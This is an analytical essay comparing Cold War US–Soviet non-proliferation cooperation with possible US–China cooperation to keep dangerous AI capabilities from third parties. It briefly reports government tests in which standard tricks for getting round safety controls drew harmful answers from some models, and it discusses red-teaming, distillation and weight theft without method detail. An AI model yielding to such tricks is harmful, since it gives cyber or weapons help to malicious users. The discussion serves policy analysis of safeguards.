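# US–Soviet cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether rival AI powers could do the same

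## The treaty, the rivalry and the question about AI

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to states or groups that do not have them. Proliferation means this spread, not the growth of existing arsenals.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union did more than any other states to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, though they had by far the most themselves. From the early 1960s onwards, each had thousands of warheads for use against the other. They jointly drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and worked out supplier controls with other exporting states, which were common rules on what nuclear equipment and material to sell and on what conditions. Washington and Moscow later worked together against nuclear terrorism.

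Some people now ask whether the United States and China could cooperate in a similar way to keep the most dangerous capabilities of artificial intelligence from third parties, meaning any other state or group. How far the comparison holds depends on what the United States and the Soviet Union were controlling.

### Why fissile material was the hard part

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither can be mined in usable form. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a weapon needs, and separating it takes very large plants because the isotopes are chemically almost identical. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and another type of plant must then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel.

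Most of the money spent on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went on producing enriched uranium and plutonium. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, by the end of 1945 the government had spent about $1.19 billion on Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, and $390 million on Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium. Los Alamos, the laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, cost $74 million. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on the blog Restricted Data, puts these shares at 63, 21 and 4 per cent of the total. The Oak Ridge figure includes a headquarters and a research laboratory, so it slightly overstates the cost of the material, but nothing else in the budget came close.

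In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California began testing how far a country could get toward a nuclear weapon without secret information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, has reconstructed this "Nth Country Experiment". Livermore hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, later added a third, and told them to design a credible weapon using only the open literature. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions wouldn't give them hints. After about three years they had a design, which a senior Livermore scientist later told them would have produced an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

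*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) argues that the experiment does not prove that designing a bomb is easy, though people often cite it as proof. Censors removed the passages that would settle whether the design worked, and the few surviving parts of Livermore's own critique suggest that the young physicists were too confident about the yield. The Hiroshima remark is one man's recollection, decades later, of a private comment. The physicists were also not average graduates, since the laboratory's briefer placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

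Knowledge was a real obstacle, and skill that comes only from practice was a larger one. A state with money and time can hire physicists and correct a poor design, but it still needs fissile material. According to the National Security Archive's summary, an appendix to the Livermore report identified plutonium production as the major expense of an Nth country's weapon. A reactor and processing plants would cost some $60 million, and fuel and several hundred staff would then cost about $10 million a year. Outsiders could inspect plants on that scale, which are hard to hide, and could refuse to sell the parts that most countries would have to buy abroad.

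### Five tests and a forecast

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

On 21 March 1963, between the French and Chinese tests, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then raised the upper figure to 25. He was arguing for a treaty, and said this might happen "unless we are successful".

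The month before, his own Defense Department had predicted only eight more nuclear states, for a total of twelve, in a memorandum cited by Jennifer Knox and Squassoni (2021) in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*. (They also give Kennedy's number as 25 *new* states, a common mistake, but his number included the existing ones.) Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that had tested by 1964, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. How much the treaty contributed to the gap between forecast and outcome is disputed.

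### What the treaty requires

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state get them. The other members must not accept or make nuclear weapons, and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) apply safeguards, which are inspections and material accounting to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. No member may export nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. All members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy,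 and all must negotiate "in good faith" towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

The treaty sets no limit on any of the five arsenals and no date by which they must shrink. It entered into force in 1970, and Squassoni counts 57 states that had joined by the end of that year. The members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and there are now 191 of them.

### The arms race alongside it

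US–Soviet cooperation went well beyond drafting the treaty. In *The Good Old Days of the Cold War*, a 2018 article for War on the Rocks, William Potter and Sarah Bidgood describe American and Soviet officials sharing sensitive intelligence, writing export rules and meeting regularly to discuss either side's proliferation concerns. The two countries cooperated so consistently that states without nuclear weapons complained of "superpower collusion".

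Meanwhile the arsenals looked like this, in estimates by the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen that an Indian disarmament coalition reprinted in CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*:

| State | Warheads in 1968 | Warheads in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29,224 | 24,401 |
| Soviet Union | 9,399 | 45,000 |
| Britain | 280 | 300 |
| France | 36 | 355 |
| China | 35 | 425 |
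| Total | 38,974 | 70,481 |

The Soviet figures, including the round 45,000, are outside estimates, not counts. The American estimates can be checked against official numbers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) lists 29,561 warheads for 1968 and 23,317 for 1986, so the estimates were off by about one per cent for 1968 and nearly five per cent for 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates the 1986 world peak at about 70,300, almost the same as the older total.

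The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew nearly fivefold after 1968, which alone accounts for the rise in the world total. The American stockpile, often pictured as growing alongside it, had peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and was about a quarter smaller by 1986. Warhead counts leave out accuracy, range and explosive power, so this decline did not mean the United States had stopped competing. When the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1968, it had about a third as many warheads as the United States and was catching up fast. The treaty allowed it to continue while barring new nuclear states.

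The table also shows that the two superpowers held more than 98 per cent of the warheads in both years. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built about 97 per cent of the some 125,000 warheads produced since 1945. The two therefore did not work against proliferation out of fear that a newcomer would soon match them in numbers.

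### How AI capabilities spread

AI diffusion is the spread of an AI capability beyond its first developers. The capabilities at issue first appear in frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers.

A capability can spread in four ways. The developer can publish the model's weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot undo this release. Others can copy the capability, chiefly by distillation, in which they put many questions to a model and train a second model on the answers. The second model acquires much of the first one's ability, even though its makers never see the first model's weights. An intruder or an insider can steal the weights. Finally, another developer can develop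 the same capability independently, with its own data, computing power and methods.

Most of these have nuclear parallels, though distillation has no close one. In the collection that Squassoni edited, Mark Hibbs recalls that India made its 1974 nuclear explosive using a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use. He adds that at about the same time, a scientist serving Pakistan's programme stole uranium enrichment know-how from a project in the Netherlands. But a reactor serves only the country that receives it, whereas one release of weights can supply any number of users. Pakistan also had to build and run enrichment plants after the theft, while someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough computing power to run them.

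Governments repeatedly raise cyberattacks and biological weapons when they discuss how third parties might misuse such models. A model that can find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them could give a small criminal group the capabilities of a skilled intelligence service. The fear with biological weapons is that a model could guide someone with little training through work that used to need an expert. Rivals have different incentives to cooperate on each. Governments use cyberattacks against one another, so each rival has a reason to want the best tools for itself even as it worries about criminals getting them. An infectious disease is much harder to aim, and one released by a terrorist group anywhere could spread to both rivals' populations.

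### Three views, and where they divide

The question is whether two powers that are racing each other can still act together to keep a capability from third parties. This is narrower than whether they can stop racing. The United States and the Soviet Union produced the NPT while continuing their arms race.

One view is that the superpowers cooperated because they faced a shared danger, and that the United States and China could do so for the same reason. Potter and Bidgood's account of the nuclear record supports this explanation of superpower cooperation. A second view is that the superpowers were protecting their own position. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013), an essay by Campbell Craig and Jan Ruzicka, argues that the non-proliferation regime has come to serve the great powers, and those who read the history this way expect any American and Chinese arrangement on AI to do the same.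 A third view is that the motives hardly matter, because there is nothing like fissile material to withhold in AI, so nobody can contain it as the superpowers contained the bomb.

These are not strict alternatives. Someone could think the superpowers acted from self-interest and still expect Washington and Beijing to cooperate, since a wish to stay ahead of everyone else is a motive that two rivals can have in common. Someone else could accept every word of the shared-danger story and think it useless for AI. Much of the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

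- **Did the rivals' interests match?** If Washington and Moscow wanted the same thing from the start, a common fear may have been enough. If they spent years disagreeing about which countries' access to the bomb counted as proliferation, then cooperation depended on a bargain between them. The same question applies to Washington and Beijing, whose officials have held talks on AI.
- **What did the rivals have to give other states?** Countries that gave up the bomb expected something back. An AI arrangement that offers outsiders nothing might find few takers.
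- **Did restraint survive when it was costly?** Refusing a weapon to an enemy is easy. The harder cases are those in which a superpower had to press an ally, lose a sale or give up an advantage over its rival.
- **Did it work?** Nine nuclear states is far fewer than Kennedy feared, but some countries might have stayed out for reasons that had little to do with the treaty.
- **Did it reach non-state actors?** The NPT binds governments. Much of the worry about AI concerns terrorist groups, criminal organisations and individuals acting without any government's authority.
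- **Does AI offer anything to control?** Non-proliferation relied on a material that is scarce, expensive to make and possible to count. Advanced computer chips and closely guarded model weights are the likeliest substitutes, and people disagree about how long either would hold.

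## The case that a shared danger makes rivals cooperate

On this view, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against proliferation because both knew that more nuclear states would leave them worse off. *Once and Future Partners* (2018), a book edited by Potter and Bidgood at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, holds that leaders in both capitals recognised that proliferation "would serve neither country's interests", even when they disagreed about much else. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), applies the same idea to AI in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), writing that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient to bring even strategic rivals to ...".

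On this view, rivals can cooperate without goodwill. Bidgood and Potter (2021) say in *End of an Era* that US and Soviet leaders cooperated because, after coming close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, they concluded that their societies' survival depended on reducing nuclear risks, not because either side had found a new morality or warmed to the other's ideology.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises, with the factual question that tests each one, the argument runs like this:

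1. Both rivals are vulnerable to a third party that has the capability. For AI, the test is whether Washington and Beijing fear the same third parties.
2. Neither rival gains from the third party's having it. The negotiations of 1957 to 1968 test this for the bomb, since they show whether Moscow and Washington objected to the same countries. Cases where restraint meant pressing an ally or losing a sale are a harder test.
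3. Each rival can restrain the sources it controls. This depends on whether AI has anything that a government can withhold and count, and on whether controls built for states can also reach terrorists.
4. The two do better by acting together than by acting separately. If that is right, the NPT should have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Other states also had to go along with it, so it matters what they received in return.

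It follows that the two have good reason to act together against the third party, even while they compete over nearly everything else.

The second premise is the easiest to overlook. A state can be vulnerable to a newcomer and still welcome it if the newcomer frightens the state's rival more.

### What kept the superpowers at it

The American response to India's nuclear explosion in 1974 illustrates the argument. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, worried that the United States would look like "everyone's maiden aunt" if it pushed for stricter export rules. According to Potter and Bidgood's War on the Rocks article, Kissinger's staff suggested bringing in the Soviets first. His deputy, Robert Ingersoll, observed that Soviet policy was at least as restrictive as American policy in every area of nuclear exports.

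The result was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which drew up common supplier controls. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who ran President Carter's non-proliferation policy from 1977 to 1979, twice led the American delegation to its meetings in London. In an interview for the television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nye said the aim was to stop suppliers from competing over "who could sell the most dangerous thing to get the contracts". As Nye remembered it, Moscow might have held out longer for a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, but Washington knew that France would never agree, and the Soviets accepted a weaker text that all fifteen suppliers could support. This clearly supports the fourth premise, because a seller who is careful alone loses the contract to someone else.

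Potter and Bidgood give much of the credit for this cooperation to individuals, not just to the shared danger. Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn, a Soviet and an American negotiator of the NPT, trusted each other enough to settle the scope of IAEA inspections during a hike near Lake Geneva. Institutions also mattered, above all the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave non-proliferation a permanent advocate inside the American government. It also helped that leaders made the subject a priority. Nikita Khrushchev personally discussed rules for peaceful nuclear explosions, meant for jobs such as digging canals, with the American envoy Averell Harriman at a US–Soviet athletics meeting.

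The last factor Bidgood and Potter identify is the habit of contact, which they argue leads to further cooperation. Senior officials from the US and Soviet foreign ministries met every six months to discuss proliferation.

Officials also kept non-proliferation separate from other disputes. Over two years, American and Soviet experts drafted a ban on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They kept working after news broke that the United States planned to deploy a neutron bomb. Potter and Bidgood call non-proliferation work "largely immune" to the political turmoil around it. But after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Nye wrote in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1982) that US–Soviet cooperation seemed to have diminished, particularly in arms control, and he doubted that a common interest would necessarily survive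 the tension.

How could two states cooperate on one nuclear question while racing on another? Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, answers with the idea of a regime, meaning a set of rules and expectations that states follow in a particular area. No regime governed the US–Soviet security relationship as a whole. Nye found that regimes could still constrain the two countries on narrower questions, and looked at five nuclear areas:

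- the destructive power of the weapons
- the problem of keeping control of them
- proliferation
- the stability of the arms race
- the structure of the deterrent forces

The two governments had learned different amounts in each. They could therefore agree on proliferation without first settling the rest.

"Learning" here means that a government comes to see its own interest differently. Nye gave an example in his interview, though it concerns an ally. In 1977 France was defending its contract to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Nye showed a French official intelligence that Pakistan was trying to develop a weapon, and the official replied, "If this is true, we'll have to change our position." Nye attributed the change to the information, not to American pressure. If that is right, a shared danger changes a government's position only once the government recognizes the danger,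 and much of the work of securing cooperation is sharing evidence.

Potter and Bidgood chose their seven cases because the superpowers cooperated in them, so the cases can't show how often a shared danger failed to produce cooperation. The years after the Cold War are more informative. They judged that by 2021 many American and Russian interests were still complementary, but most of the joint work had stopped. Regular contact had lapsed and personal ties had faded. Around the time Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, each side's worry about the other had displaced its worry about loose nuclear material. Potter and Bidgood conclude that a shared objective is necessary for cooperation but not sufficient.

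So the best-informed holders of this view defend a weaker version than Greminger's. They hold that a shared danger gives rivals a motive to cooperate, but that people and institutions have to turn that motive into action. This fits the record better than the simple version. It is also harder to refute, since its defenders can always blame a failure on missing contacts or a lack of priority.

### The same argument applied to AI

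The AI proposals differ mainly in what they would withhold. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University discuss the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Kyle Chan, who wrote the lead essay, wants to deny them a model's help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons. The two governments would do three things:

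- agree on common guidelines for what deployed models must refuse to do
- share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts and patterns of behaviour
- set up a hotline, in case a group attacks one country and disguises the attack as coming from the other

Chan supports common guidelines to prevent "safety arbitrage," in which malicious users will turn to one country's models if those have weaker safeguards. The nuclear suppliers who met in London faced the same problem in selling reactors and reprocessing plants.

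The Chinese contributors agree, with conditions. Zheng Lefeng writes that the aim is to restrict non-state actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities, not to constrain either country's AI development. Qi Haotian would start with small steps, such as both countries separately adopting safeguards on chemical and biological outputs. Qi opposes broad limits on AI diffusion because they could hold back poorer countries.

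Michael O'Hanlon, the other American, is more doubtful. Laboratories and computers are harder to control than weapons that require large, distinctive facilities, and O'Hanlon expects efforts to control them to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose. He ends the essay by urging China and Taiwan to find a settlement both can accept, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that rivals can keep this subject separate from their other disputes.

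In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs article, Knight and Singer (2026) also want to stop malicious users from getting dangerous help, wherever they live. They report that in US government tests, standard tricks for getting round a model's safety controls drew harmful responses from models made by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for comparable American models. The figures come from one government testing its rival's products, and newer models have come out since. But whatever the exact gap, an attacker can use a weakly protected model from either country against both.

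Knight and Singer propose that the two governments discuss how to look for dangers without revealing what they find. The talks would cover how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model to expose its weaknesses, and how to run laboratory studies that use harmless stand-ins to test whether a model helps people make dangerous substances. Each side would keep its specific attack methods and biological findings to itself. They would also discuss safeguards outside the model, such as content filters and usage restrictions, but not its inner workings. Knight and Singer want these talks kept separate from the ups and downs of the wider relationship, and they want technical experts from outside government to take part.

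This limits what a rival could learn, but the safeguards that are safest to discuss are outside the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Knight and Singer themselves note that open models dominate China's AI industry.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, goes further. It proposes preventing terrorists and other rogue actors from obtaining advanced chips, model weights and dangerous answers from AI models. Governments would track chip shipments and stocks, use chips that can report their location, and protect weights from theft. Developers would make their models resist misuse. The paper bases these proposals on the controls used for fissile material and the ingredients for chemical weapons.

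The same paper predicts that the great powers will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage destabilising AI projects. This would require even less goodwill than the cooperation Potter and Bidgood describe. A government could also do much of this at home, without an agreement.

That raises a question about the fourth premise. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. The nuclear record gives this some support. Bidgood and Potter find that Washington and Moscow often disagreed about how dangerous a country was, and that matching export controls were generally easier to achieve than joint diplomacy. Parallel action can still leave gaps for safety arbitrage, so each government would at least need to know what the other was doing.

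The United States and China also could not do everything by themselves. Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that some of the most useful measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to happen worldwide, but argues that the two countries must lay the foundation. In the Brookings collection, Zheng likewise calls their cooperation necessary but far from sufficient.

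Some Chinese scholars also support starting with non-state actors. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy calls their misuse of AI "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposes that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. These scholars' views do not commit Beijing. There has also been some official interest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promising a protocol on keeping models from non-state actors.

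### Who bears the cost

Even if all four premises are true, the rivals may fail to cooperate, because a shared danger doesn't settle how they would split the cost of averting it. Suppose that stopping a newcomer would cost 6 units, and would be worth 5 to Moscow and 4 to Washington. Neither would pay the whole cost alone, but together they would gain 9, so a deal is worth making. Both would be better off if Washington paid more than 1 and less than 4 and Moscow paid the rest. Each therefore has a reason to hold out for better terms within that range, and the newcomer may test its bomb before they agree.

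Rivals may also have unequal stakes in avoiding a shared danger, as Nye warned in 1982. Many of the states most likely to acquire nuclear weapons, among them India, Pakistan, Korea, Taiwan and Iraq, were much nearer to the Soviet Union than to the United States. Some analysts therefore thought the Soviet Union had more to lose. Anyone who counted every Soviet loss as an American gain could ask why the United States should help stop the spread.

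In AI, a rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would probably restrict Chinese developers more, because they rely more on open release. Helping a rival with safety also carries a risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites US–Soviet cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, as a case in which making a competitor safer made the United States safer. But it warns that technical help to make Chinese AI safer could also make it more capable.

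Potter and Bidgood reply that interests can be "mutual, if asymmetrical", and that officials who care enough about the danger will accept an unequal burden, as they say both sides did over South Africa in 1977. Noah Mayhew's chapter in *End of an Era* gives a more detailed example, a programme to return highly enriched uranium to Russia from research reactors that Moscow had supplied abroad. The United States paid for most of the work outside Russia. Russia got uranium cheaply for its energy programmes, and Poland, a participant, got rid of spent fuel that it would eventually have had no room to store. The parties extended the arrangement for ten years in December 2013, just after the crisis in Ukraine began, and shipments from Poland continued until September 2016.

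The uranium programme shows that rivals can divide a cost unevenly and keep to the bargain through a serious crisis. But it was a favourable case, because one party was willing to pay most of the bill and another made money. AI is also much better known than the programme was. Mayhew says too few people in Washington knew about the programme for it to become a political target.

Proposals for AI cooperation usually limit what each side must give up. Knight and Singer would share methods but not findings, and RAND suggests that risk-management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical work. Two governments that distrust each other could plausibly accept that much. Restricting the release of open-weight models would be a far larger concession, and neither the Brookings contributors nor Knight and Singer say what Washington could offer Beijing in exchange.

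## The case that the superpowers were guarding their own position

Washington and Moscow also had a self-interested reason to oppose new nuclear states, because each one weakened their own power over other countries. A country with nuclear weapons is harder to threaten and less dependent on a protector. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) point out in *The End of Inhibition?* that the strongest states lose most from this, because they could otherwise use military force almost anywhere.

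Some scholars who hold this view see the superpowers as a cartel that worked together to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Others think each superpower was mainly trying to control its own allies. Two governments that each have their own reasons for restraint may need much less from each other than the members of a cartel, who have to strike a bargain and keep it.

### Why a cartel needs willing members

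Political scientists have usually read the NPT in one of two ways. In the "grand bargain" reading, states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. In the "cartel" reading, the superpowers forced the treaty on everyone else. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two in a game-theoretic model, which works out what each state would do given what it expects the others to do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

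1. Most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one full of them, so they will stay out if they expect others to stay out too.
2. A few states want the bomb regardless. If they get it, their neighbours have reason to reconsider.
3. Only the superpowers can stop a determined state, and they have to do it together.
4. Coercion is expensive, so the superpowers can afford it only if there are few states to coerce.
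5. Most states comply willingly because they expect the superpowers to stop the few that don't.

The third step depends on the target having no other patron to turn to. If Washington threatened to cut off a country's aid, Moscow could replace the aid and gain a client. Anderson and colleagues cite the political scientist Vipin Narang, who calls working on a bomb under a powerful patron's protection "sheltered pursuit". A superpower that enforced the rules alone would bear the whole burden and might also lose allies to its rival.

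Coe and Vaynman call this collusion rather than cooperation because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense. To test the theory, they compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when a state failed to join the treaty or broke its rules. They report that, as they had predicted, the superpowers pressured reluctant states, and neither offered help or reassurance to a state seeking the bomb.

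The historian Leopoldo Nuti found mistakes in this evidence. In his review for *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Nuti notes that Coe and Vaynman list Italy as an early supporter that needed no American pressure, but Italy fought hard against the treaty and ratified it only in 1975, the last Western European country except France. Nuti also disputes their claim that neither superpower interfered with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc, since the United States used the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow.

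The Italian mistake matters because the theory depends on there being few reluctant states. The cases where a superpower held back are also hard to interpret. Moscow had little reason to help South Korea or Taiwan get the bomb, whether or not it had an understanding with Washington. The informative cases are those, such as Romania, in which a country might have changed patrons.

### What the cartel offered and threatened

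Coe and Vaynman explain why the superpowers would act together. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Verdier assumes they would. He treats them as a single player and asks what they would have to offer or threaten to make each of the other states comply.

Verdier considers two rival neighbouring states. Being the only one with the bomb is worth *z*, and building it costs *c*, so a state that arms alone gains *z* − *c*. The more bitter the rivalry, the larger *z* is. A state will sign the treaty only if the reward for joining and the penalty for staying out add up to at least *z* − *c*.

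A state could also sign and then cheat. If inspectors miss a cheat with probability *q*, the reward for joining and the penalty for cheating must together come to at least (*z* − *c*) / (1 − *q*). Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *z* be 10 and *c* be 4, so that the temptation is 6, and let inspectors miss half of all cheats:

| Penalty for staying out | Reward needed | Penalty for cheating needed |
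|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 |

Heavier threats against outsiders save money on rewards but require heavier penalties to stop members from cheating. Verdier argues that this is because threats bring in reluctant states, which are harder to keep from cheating.

A single treaty is easy to negotiate but gives every state the same terms. If those terms were generous enough to persuade the most reluctant state, the superpowers would be conceding more than necessary to all the others. Verdier therefore expects them to rely on the treaty alone for states that give up little by joining, add individual deals for harder cases, and exclude and penalise states that would require too many concessions.

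Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, which had no great interest in the bomb, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium only after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its forces in the country. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

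Verdier also compared how quickly countries ratified the treaty. At any given time, a country in a long-running rivalry was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar country without one, and a superpower's promise of defence made ratification 71 per cent more likely. But these patterns appeared only after Verdier separated out the members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries. These members were slower to join despite the American guarantee, and Verdier has no ready explanation for the delay.

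Ratification also slowed by about half between 1977 and 1991, when the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group were divided and stopped meeting. Verdier takes this as evidence that a weaker cartel attracts fewer members. It could be, but other changes may also explain the difference between periods, including the worsening of the Cold War after 1979 and its eventual end.

In *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), another set of reviews, Vaynman draws on research by Dane Swango to question whether the promise of help with nuclear energy persuaded countries to join the treaty. The United States was mostly promising to continue what it was already doing, and countries could get American help without joining. If so, defence guarantees and threats did more to bring countries in than the treaty's own terms.

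### Each superpower restraining its own side

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) starts from American policy rather than a deal with Moscow. He argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been a separate aim of American strategy since the nuclear age began. Washington used treaties, defence guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action against "friend and foe alike" to protect itself from nuclear attack, but also to keep its freedom of action.

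This helps explain why the superpowers opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, which puzzled an influential group of theorists who held that these weapons make states cautious and war less likely. Kenneth Waltz even suggested that "more may be better". If that were so, the superpowers should not have minded a few more nuclear states. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) counts non-proliferation among the policies that this school failed to predict or explain. On Gavin's view, Washington could still object to a state getting the bomb even if the bomb made that state cautious, because the state would be harder to influence.

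Promises to defend other countries help explain how the superpowers could oppose proliferation while building up their own arsenals. A country is more likely to do without the bomb if a stronger one promises to defend it. Gavin notes in *Forum, No. 8* that such a promise required the protector to have more nuclear weapons, not fewer.

Soviet policy has a similar explanation in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller. They treat each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of weaker states whose loyalty it had to keep, and describe three ways in which the rivals affected each other's hierarchies during the 1950s:

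- **Shaming.** Soviet criticism pushed the United States into Atoms for Peace, a programme that offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology and was meant to strengthen or win their loyalty.
- **Outbidding.** The Soviet Union answered with a technology-sharing programme of its own.
- **Cooperation.** Both then saw that the technology could weaken their control over the countries receiving it, so they worked together to create the IAEA, which would place safeguards on nuclear assistance.

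The superpowers' competition helped to create the problem they later cooperated on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were a far-sighted cartel. Miller, who describes them as "learning on the job", asks in the 2015 forum why they didn't build a strong regime in the 1950s, when their lead was greatest. Instead, they spread nuclear technology to clients and made the compromises needed for the NPT only after China's test in 1964.

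Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have the bomb. Both superpowers changed their minds after dealing with an ally that had acquired it and become harder to manage: France for the United States, and China for the Soviet Union.

### An illustration in numbers

A toy example with invented figures shows why that change matters. Suppose each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb. Arming the ally adds 3 to its patron's payoff, because the alliance is stronger, and subtracts 5 from the rival's. In the last column, an ally's bomb also subtracts 4 from its own patron's payoff, because the ally becomes less obedient and might start a war its patron doesn't want.

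| What this superpower does | What its rival does | Result if an ally's bomb does its patron no harm | Result if it costs its patron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Arms its ally | Holds back | 3 | −1 |
| Holds back | Arms its ally | −5 | −5 |
| Arms its ally | Arms its ally | −2 | −6 |

If an ally's bomb doesn't harm its patron, each superpower does better by arming its ally, whatever the other does. Both therefore arm their allies, and each ends up with a payoff of −2. Each would get 0 if neither armed its ally, but that would take a bargain each could trust the other to keep.

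If a superpower loses 4 when its own ally gets the bomb, arming that ally leaves it worse off by 1, again whatever the other superpower does. Both therefore hold back without any bargain. They switch from arming allies to holding back as soon as the loss exceeds 3.

There is some evidence of restraint without a bargain. Soon after the Second World War, as Anderson and colleagues note, the United States cut off nuclear cooperation that it had promised to Britain, its partner in the Manhattan Project. But by the late 1950s Washington was sharing some nuclear technology and weapons with its NATO allies, so it must have thought the gain was worth the risk.

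Even if neither superpower wants to arm its allies, some states will try to build the bomb themselves. Suppose that a world without new nuclear states is worth 10 to each superpower, and that each has to spend 2 to stop each of these states. With two such states, each superpower spends 4 and comes out 6 ahead. With five, they break even. With eight, each would spend 16 and lose 6, so they give up.

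The burden is also easier to bear when the superpowers act together. If one had to carry both shares, or 4 per holdout, it could manage only two holdouts. Even that assumes its rival stands aside, when the rival might help the holdouts.

The number of holdouts isn't fixed either. If the superpowers stopped enforcing the rules, states that had complied because they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons would have a reason to arm. A regime that had been sustainable could therefore collapse quickly after a few more states defied it.

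### West Germany and strategic parity

Nuti's main objection is that Coe and Vaynman misjudge why the superpowers changed course. French and Chinese defiance may have had some influence, but Nuti thinks that Moscow's main concern was always West Germany, and that the decisive change was strategic parity, as the Soviet Union gradually built a nuclear force that could match the American one.

While the Soviet Union could barely strike the United States, Washington could place nuclear weapons in Europe and give allies some say over them at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could hit American cities, a war that began through an ally's mistake could destroy the United States. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger clear. Both superpowers then wanted to stabilise Europe, and above all to keep the bomb from West Germany. In Nuti's account, non-proliferation was partly a result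 of this wider settlement, not its cause.

Nuti's review supports the point about Germany with the historian Balazs Szalontai's evidence on Soviet policy. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help balance China.

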